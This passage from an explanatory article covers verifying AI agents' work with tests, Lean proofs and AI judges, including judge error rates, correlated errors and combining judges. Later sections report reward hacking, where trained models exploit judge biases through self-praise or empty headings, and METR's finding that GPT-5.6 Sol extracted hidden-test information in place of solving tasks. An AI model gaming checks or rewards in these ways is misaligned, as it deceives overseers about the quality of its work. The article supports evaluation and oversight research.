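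AI models can help with this comparison, but they miss some of the problems that people find. After its first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then inspected the code, ran the tests, and looked at why earlier attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

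The agent-based review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it. The two reviews differed most on tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-based review. A company that relies on agents to review its tests may therefore miss the flaw most likely to let wrong work pass. Some of the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag may also be broken.

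### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean is far more trustworthy than a typical test suite because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms, whereas tests cover only a sample of cases. A reader should still confirm that the proof has no unproved assumptions and doesn't contain `sorry`, the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. Even then, the check establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may not match the intended claim.

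OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October 2026 shows how much this leaves for people to examine. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

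A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean.

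For the results that do have a Lean version, someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Suppose the translator accidentally restricts a theorem to numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is automatically true. Lean would accept the proof, but the intended theorem would remain unproved. To catch this, an expert has to read the formal statement and its definitions, though usually not the whole proof.

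A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals $-1$ at $x = 0$, while the original expression equals $1$. The model was supposed to translate this proof into Lean, but instead it found the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the successful Lean check as confirmation of the written argument would have accepted a wrong argument.

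They found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, and published a Lean version alongside the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs $m+5$ derivatives, and it relies on a different calculation.

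Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen considers the mismatch unlikely to be fatal, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Because of the mismatch, mathematicians who want to build on a lemma in the paper can't assume that Lean has verified it.

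The three mathematicians also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve for every program. But this result is about the hardest possible texts, so we can't infer from it how often AI models mistranslate ordinary proofs.

Lean can't show whether a result matters. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae, he found only seven relevant, and only one was formally verified. A correct result may also be of little use if nobody can follow the paper. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible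 that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

A proof checker also can't establish that an idea is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A person or an AI judge with web access might have found those papers by searching the literature.

### Dividing the work between programs and judges

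One way to combine the methods is to assign each requirement to a method that can check it. For the billing fix, a program can count the charges, read the upgrade's start date from the database, and confirm that the outgoing mail log is empty. A judge can then assess whether the code is easy to maintain and whether the tests match what the engineer asked for.

Wei and colleagues describe a similar division for desktop tasks. In a diagram, a program can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes. They label such criteria for an AI judge that looks at the screenshot. Only 17 of the tasks they generated had a criterion like this, but their process favoured tasks that programs could check, so the share in ordinary office work could be much higher. They also left these tasks out of their results, so the benchmark doesn't measure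 how well program checks and an AI judge work together.

A company can also run the tests first and send only the passing changes to a judge. Take the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 800 of them correct, and a judge that accepts 90% of correct work and rejects 70% of wrong work. Now add tests that pass 95% of correct work and reject 70% of wrong work:

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
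|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Tests, then judge, with independent errors | 684 | 18 | 2.6% |
| Tests, then judge, if both miss the same wrong outputs | 684 | 60 | 8.1% |

The last row is slightly worse than the judge alone, because the tests reject some correct work without catching any additional errors. This row assumes the tests and the judge still make independent mistakes on correct work. Real results will probably fall between the last two rows. The overlap may be larger if the judge sees that all the tests passed and treats this as proof that the change works. Asking the judge about things the tests don't cover, such as the start date or side effects, should make the combination more useful.

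The company also needs a rule for when the program and the judge disagree. Always trusting the program would be risky. Although it agrees with people more often than the judge does, it was at fault in 76 of the 159 disagreements, or nearly half, in OpenComputer's 450 trial tasks. Those were early versions, and the repaired programs should be wrong less often. Sending every disagreement to a person would have meant reviewing 35% of the tasks, which is a lot for a company already short of reviewers.

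In mathematics, Lean can check the proof while an AI judge compares the formal version with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes lemma that concerned them. In under three and a half minutes, it found the mismatch between four and five extra derivatives and identified the relevant lines of code. A mathematician can verify a specific finding like this much faster than a general verdict that the translation is faithful. But they had told the model which lemma to examine, so it might not have found the mismatch if given the whole paper.

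## Choosing among many candidates with imperfect judges

An agent that fixes a bug only one time in ten can still be useful if its runs are cheap. An engineer can start 50 runs, have a judge check all 50 patches, and merge one that the judge accepts. At least one patch will almost certainly be correct, so the result depends mostly on how many wrong ones the judge accepts.

### Fifty patches for one bug

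Take $N$ problems with $K$ candidates each. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if candidate $j$ for problem $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i$ be the candidate that the judge picks for problem $i$. In symbols, the generation-verification gap that Saad-Falcon and colleagues define is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\, y_{ij}}_{\text{Pass@}K} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{i c_i}}_{\text{success rate}}$$

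If each candidate is independently correct with probability $p$, then Pass@K is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.1$ and 50 candidates, it is 99.5%.

Now suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. On average, 5 of the 50 patches are correct and 45 are wrong, so the judge accepts 4.5 of each. If the engineer merges an accepted patch at random, it has a 50% chance of being correct, and the gap is 49.5 percentage points.

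More runs don't help. With 500 patches, the judge accepts about 45 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, and the chance is still 50%. The share of accepted work that is correct depends on $p$ and the judge's two error rates, but not on $K$. A better judge does help, particularly one that rejects more wrong work:

| True positive rate | True negative rate | Correct patches accepted (of 5) | Wrong patches accepted (of 45) | Chance that an accepted patch is correct |
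|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 90% | 99% | 4.5 | 0.45 | 91% |
| 50% | 99% | 2.5 | 0.45 | 85% |

The judge in the last row is far more useful here than the one in the first row, even though it rejects half of the good patches. The engineer needs only one good patch, so losing some is acceptable, though for about one bug in 20 this judge would accept nothing. A strict judge is therefore better suited to choosing among many candidates than to approving single runs. When Subramanian tested Claude Opus 5.5 on web-agent runs, it accepted 54% of the successful runs and only 3% of the failed ones. At those rates, if one candidate in ten were correct, two-thirds of the accepted candidates would be correct.

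The example assumes that the judge's errors are scattered evenly across bugs. If they cluster on certain bugs, the engineer will do better than 50% on average, but extra runs still won't rescue the bugs that the judge gets wrong. The example also assumes a yes/no verdict. A judge that gives scores can pick the highest-scoring patch, and then more candidates can help, provided that the highest scores really do go to correct patches. (Picking the top score also favours patches that the judge overrates.)

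### Is checking easier than producing?

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can multiply two given primes and compare the result. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this a computational gap, and distinguishes it from a factual gap, such as recognising a name you couldn't recall, and an aesthetic gap, such as recognising great prose you couldn't write. The paper uses "generation-verification gap" for how much better a model is at checking than at producing, so a large gap in this sense helps anyone who relies on judges.

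Fixing a bug has some of this asymmetry. One test can show whether an upgrade still results in a double charge, while finding the cause could take a day. But confirming that the patch breaks nothing else in the billing system could take longer than writing it.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which makes checking an answer about as hard as producing one. In the study, 15 models answered about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, with 64 attempts per problem. Each model then judged a sample of all 15 models' answers, half of them correct where possible, without seeing the right answer.

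Problem difficulty mainly affected the true positive rate. As problems got harder, judges rejected more correct answers, while their ability to reject wrong ones showed no consistent trend. This fits the idea that judges first solve the problem themselves, often get hard ones wrong, and then mistake a correct answer for a wrong one. On hard problems, the judge's own working contained an error of this kind in 39.1% of false rejections, so the rest must have other causes.

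The strength of the model that wrote the answers mainly affected the true negative rate. When judging maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the gap wasn't just due to the stronger model failing only on harder problems. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. A stronger model might overlook one case early on but reason consistently after that, so its solution reads well.

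The difference between a true negative rate of 68% and one of 17% is enough to make a judge nearly useless. Suppose half of the answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones. Then 26% of the accepted answers are wrong at the higher rate and 48% at the lower rate, which is hardly better than the 50% that would be wrong without a judge.

A more capable judge helps mainly on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was also little better as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

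A cheap agent with a good judge can nearly match a more expensive agent with the same judge. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was only 2.5 points.

All 15 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. Zhou and colleagues saw the same general pattern in reasoning models and in a much larger open model, which suggests that it isn't limited to small or simple judges. Both judges and the agents they check have improved since then. A company that upgrades its agent should therefore test its judge again, even if the judge hasn't changed.

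### Recognising a fact without knowing it

Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models could tell whether a proposed cure was correct before they could name the cure. When training continued on unrelated material, they also kept the ability to recognise the fact longer than the ability to state it.

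The third finding is less encouraging for judges. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new cure in place of the old one, the models named the new cure but accepted both as correct. The new training material contained no statement that the old cure was wrong, and real updates often lack one too.

To see whether this holds for current models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked whether a proposed score was right, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it checked its own answers at those rates, 87% of the ones it accepted would be correct. The real figure is probably lower, because the wrong scores in the test were made by deliberately altering the right ones, and a model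 may be more likely to accept its own mistakes.

Plausible errors were indeed harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues asked both model families whether a song held a certain position in the US music charts in a given week. Both were more likely to wrongly answer yes if the song had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random top-ten song. An agent's work could contain the same kind of error, such as last year's tax rate in a billing system. A judge that can look up the current rate should do better, although the study didn't test this.

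Letting the models reason for longer didn't improve their overall accuracy at recognising facts, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. In Subramanian's results on maths and logic, by contrast, reasoning helped a lot. Presumably a model can work out a calculation by thinking longer, but can't recall a basketball score it never learned.

### Weaver: combining many weak judges

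If one judge isn't good enough, a company can use several. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that uses 33 open models as judges. Some are language models prompted to judge whether an answer is correct, and others are reward models, which developers train to score answers according to human preferences. These judges vary greatly in quality, so simply averaging their scores lets the bad ones make the combined score less accurate.

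Weaver first makes the judges comparable by rescaling every score to between 0 and 1 and turning it into a yes-or-no vote. It also drops judges whose votes carry little information, such as one that accepts nearly everything when only half of the answers are correct.

The next step is to estimate how reliable each remaining judge is without knowing which answers are correct. Weaver does this by looking at how often judges agree. Let $p$ again be the share of correct answers, and let $t$ and $n$ be a judge's true positive and true negative rates. If judges A and B make their errors independently, the share of answers that both accept is

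$$p\,t_A t_B + (1-p)(1-n_A)(1-n_B)$$

Suppose half of the answers are correct and the judges err independently. Two judges that each accept 90% of correct answers and reject 90% of wrong ones will both accept 41% of the answers, while two judges that toss coins will both accept only 25%. Every one of these judges accepts 50% of the answers on its own, so the coin-tossers can be identified only by how often they agree. Weaver sets up equations based on the agreement between every pair of judges and finds the accuracy rates that best fit all of them.

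Weaver then combines the votes into a probability that each answer is correct, and picks the answer with the highest probability. A vote to accept multiplies the odds by $t/(1-n)$, and a vote to reject multiplies them by $(1-t)/n$. Say a judge with both rates at 90% accepts a patch and three judges with both rates at 60% reject it, so a simple majority would reject the patch. Starting from even odds, the good judge's vote multiplies the odds by 9 and each weak judge's vote multiplies them by two-thirds. The final odds are about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that the patch is correct.

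Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this on four sets of maths, science and other exam questions, with 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy | Points below perfect selection |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 23.5 |
| Average score of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 |
| Most common of the 100 answers | 72.2% | 19.7 |
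| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 |
| Perfect selection (Pass@100) | 91.9% | 0 |

This large improvement came from better selection alone. But much more of the gap remained with smaller models. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and judges of about that size or smaller checked them, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 97.4% for perfect selection.

The weaker model has the higher ceiling partly because many of the questions are multiple choice, and a model that gives varied answers will pick the right option by luck at least once in 100 attempts. So part of the gap comes from guesses that no judge could be expected to identify. This matters less for code, where an agent is very unlikely to write a working patch by chance.

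Weaver still needs some labels to estimate what share of answers is correct and where to set each judge's threshold. Without them, its average accuracy was 79.0%. Labels for 1% of the questions (about 5 to 10) raised it to 84.5%, and labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%. More labels beyond that made no difference. Labeling exam questions takes little work, because one known answer is enough to grade all 100 attempts automatically. For the billing bug, someone would have to review each patch separately, so labeling just five such bugs with 100 patches each could take up to 500 reviews.

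Running 33 judges on 100 answers also takes far more computing than writing the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score, a technique called distillation. The model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing per question from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs, a reduction of about 97%. (The paper also reports a 99.97% reduction, which doesn't match these figures.) They trained the model on 80% of the questions in a dataset and tested it on the rest of the same dataset, so a company would probably need to train a new model for a different kind of work.

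Weaver's main weakness is that it assumes judges err independently. Two judges that copied the same coin toss would both accept 50% of the answers, as two perfect judges would if half the answers were correct. Weaver would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability and give them a lot of weight.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose three judges each accept a wrong patch 20% of the time, and the company goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will accept a wrong patch in only 10.4% of cases:

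$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

If all three accept the same wrong patches, the majority accepts 20% of them, and the second and third judges add nothing but cost.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. A common way to express this is the effective number of judges. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $r$, it is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven developers, which made them equivalent to only 2.2 uncorrelated judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

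The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above the panel's overall accuracy of 72.0% but far from the near certainty that nine independent votes would give. Some of these items are ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too. But the same kind of calculation gave four to six effective votes for the human labels, so the models' errors were more alike than people's.

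Newer and better models don't seem to solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. By the formula above, the three count as about 1.4 independent judges. For example, if three judges of the wrong patches gave identical verdicts 56% of the time and independent ones otherwise, the majority would accept about 16% of those patches, compared with 20% for a single judge and 10.4% for three independent ones.

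Using models from different developers made little difference. In the same study, the correlation between leading models was 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

Part of the correlation among leading models may come from the test itself. If a few reference labels are wrong, good judges will all be marked wrong on those items. Because these models' error rate is only about 8%, a few bad labels could have a large effect on the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges, but those judges made many more real mistakes than the leading models do. They also adjusted for how difficult the items were for the weaker judges, but this didn't reduce the correlation on this test.

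Other studies have found shared errors in different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast real events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each more than 90% accurate on stock prices, failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

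These results matter even for a company that uses a single judge, because the judge can make the same errors as the agent it checks. If both arrive at the same wrong answer, the judge will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same developer. The judges also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong.

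*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves. It measured how similar two models' answers were, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and had nine judges grade the answers of 39 models. All nine gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Companies try to avoid a judge's preference for its own model's work by choosing a judge from another developer, but that judge can still favor the work if the two models make similar mistakes.

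Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Together with Zhou's results, this suggests that judging could get harder as agents get better, because the agents' mistakes become subtler and the best available judges become more likely to share them.

### Voting, separate checks and debate

In a vote, every judge answers the same question, which can add little over using the best judge alone. Kohli's panel of nine judges scored 72.0% on the first set of sentences, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

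But the company has to know which judge is best. That was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first set, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Voting is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a company that has no labels to compare its judges with. A company that does have labels may do just as well with one good judge, at a ninth of the cost. If it still wants a panel, a smaller one may be enough, since five of Kohli's judges provided 90% of the effective votes of all nine.

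Choosing judges for their differences doesn't necessarily make the panel more accurate, because a judge with independent errors doesn't help if it makes too many of them. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On general questions, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On safety questions, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

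Weighting the votes by reliability helped Weaver a lot but hardly helped Kohli's panel, where established methods closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. This is probably because Weaver's judges differed in accuracy by up to 37.5 points, so there were bad judges to discount, while each of Kohli's judges was wrong 28% to 36% of the time. Weighting also can't correct an error that all the judges share. Hossain and colleagues developed methods that discount agreement between judges with correlated errors. They had an automatic selector choose among these methods and simpler rules for eight fact-checking datasets, and it chose a plain majority vote every time.

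Shared errors can also mislead a company that uses a panel to compare two agents. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of outputs give 1,000 votes, but only 100 independent cases. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, treating every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant winner in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair was treated as one observation.

With separate checks, each judge answers a different question, such as one criterion from a rubric, and the company accepts the patch only if it passes every check. A patch that postpones the upgrade might get past three judges asked whether it "fixes the double charge", because it does. A judge asked about the start date is more likely to catch the delay.

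The disadvantage of requiring every judge to pass a patch is that false rejections add up. If each of three judges passes 95% of correct patches and their errors are independent, only 86% of correct patches pass all three. With ten such judges, only 60% would pass. That is acceptable when there are 50 candidates to choose from, but a bigger problem when there is only one.

Separate checks have shown only a small benefit so far, at least on exam questions. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' comparison, Multi-Agent Verification, in which each judge examines one aspect of an answer, scored about 71.5%. That is 3 points better than taking the first answer, but no better than taking the most common one. Exam questions may not be a fair test, because an exam answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, while a patch can meet one requirement and fail another.

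In a debate, the judges see each other's arguments before they decide. One model might defend the billing patch while another looks for reasons to reject it. If the second model finds that upgrades now start on the first of the month, the others can confirm this by reading one line of code. In a vote without debate, if only one of three judges finds the changed date, it loses two to one even though it has the decisive argument.

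The same exchange can also make the result worse if judges in a correct minority switch to the majority's verdict. Once judges have read each other's reasoning, their agreement is no longer independent evidence, so a company should record each judge's verdict before and after the debate. Comparing both with reference labels shows whether judges more often move from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Debate also can't correct a mistake that every participant shares, because none of them will raise it. If all of the models use an old tax rate, they will agree on it however long they debate, unless one of them looks up the current rate.

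## When outputs are optimised to satisfy the judge

A judge's error rates describe the outputs they were measured on. They can get much worse once a company uses the judge's scores to decide which outputs to keep, because it is then more likely to keep those the judge overrates. This happens when a company picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, and the effect can be stronger when the company trains the agent on the judge's verdicts. The reviewed material can also contain text that sways the judge, such as the agent's own account of how well it did.

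### The best of 100 scores

Suppose an agent writes 100 candidate fixes for the billing bug and a judge gives each one a score $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is the fix's true quality and $E$ is the judge's error. Assume that both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and are independent, so the judge is no more likely to overrate bad fixes than good ones. This judge is fairly good, since it gives the better of two random fixes a higher score 75% of the time.

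The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the top score averages $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.55$. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of any given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winning fix therefore has an average true quality of about 1.77. The other half of its score is error.

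| Candidates | Average top score | Average true quality of the winner | Average quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selection is still worthwhile here, since a fix with a quality of 1.77 is better than about 96% of all fixes. But an engineer who treats the winner's score as its true quality will overestimate how good the fix is, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates. A more precise judge reduces the overestimate. If the judge's errors were half as large, the winner would have an average score of 2.80 and an average quality of 2.24.

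The most important assumption is that the errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Suppose instead that 1 fix in 100 has a feature, unrelated to its quality, that adds 10 points to its score. The judge's accuracy on random pairs would fall only from 75% to 74.5%. But a set of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one fix with this feature, and a fix that has it will almost always win. The winner's average quality would drop from 1.77 to about 0.8, so the engineer would do better with only 10 candidates, where the winner's average quality is about 1.0. If the errors have a heavy enough tail, such as a power law, the winner's expected quality eventually falls back towards that of a random fix as the number of candidates grows.

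Tuning a judge can inflate its measured agreement with humans in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt using 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt agreed only 51.9% of the time.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

In the example, 1% of the agent's fixes contain the misleading feature, no matter how many it writes, but training can raise that share. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, a judge scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If something other than quality earns a high score, the model learns to do more of it, which researchers call reward hacking.

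Developers already train web agents to satisfy a judge, because many web tasks have no result that a program can check. *Weblica* (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge after finding that it agreed with people 88% of the time. A typical training run in *OpenWebRL* (2026) makes about 43,200 calls to a judge, which cost about $545. A judge that was wrong 12% of the time would return more than 5,000 wrong verdicts in such a run.

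Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023 by training against one reward model and scoring the results with another, the "gold" model, which stood in for true quality. As training continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

Newer experiments show the same pattern when a language model applies a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring its answers. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored its answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. By then, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder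 lists, which can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" without adding content.

Claude can be wrong too, but a constant bias, such as always being too harsh, can't explain why its scores fell as the other judge's rose. Claude's errors could have changed along with the answers, but the empty headings and lists make that less likely.

A stronger training judge helps a lot. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two training judges with a panel of three leading models. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as satisfied, and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected:

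| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's medical answers | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited medical criteria that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's science answers | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited science criteria that the panel rejected | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

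GPT-4o mini looks like a usable judge on ordinary medical answers, but by the end of training, the panel found that almost two-thirds of the new credit it gave was wrong. Its typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting something the answer never stated, and accepting a related claim in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in similar proportions.

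A judge can also apply the rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Without human ratings of the same answers, though, we can't be sure the panel's preference without the rubric was right.

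To show that a judge's bias can cause reward hacking, researchers need to know what the bias is. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a bias by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally found the feature sooner when good answers already tended to have it. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. In the other two experiments, the rewarded feature was probably too rare for the model to produce by chance, which fits the idea that training amplifies what the model already does occasionally.

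These experiments all concern written answers, and the evidence for agents that act is more mixed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers robotics, reports an experiment in which training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9. When the simulator signalled whether the task was complete, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

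On the other hand, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained computer-use agents in *SeekJudge* with a judge that searches a run's screenshots for specific evidence. These agents completed an average of 29.8% of test tasks, compared with 26.5% for agents trained on the benchmark's hard-coded checks, even though the same kind of check measured the results. The agents trained on the checks did better on the training tasks, so they may have learned solutions that didn't carry over to the test tasks. Each area had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and agents trained with two other AI judges did worse than those trained on the checks in three of four comparisons. So a good judge can be a useful training signal, but the result is narrow and depends on the judge.

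### Cheating during a run

An agent can also go after the check while it is working. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of human task that it completes half the time. On some tasks, the model extracted information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR counts this as cheating, and it detected more of it than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs:

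| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, which raises the estimate.

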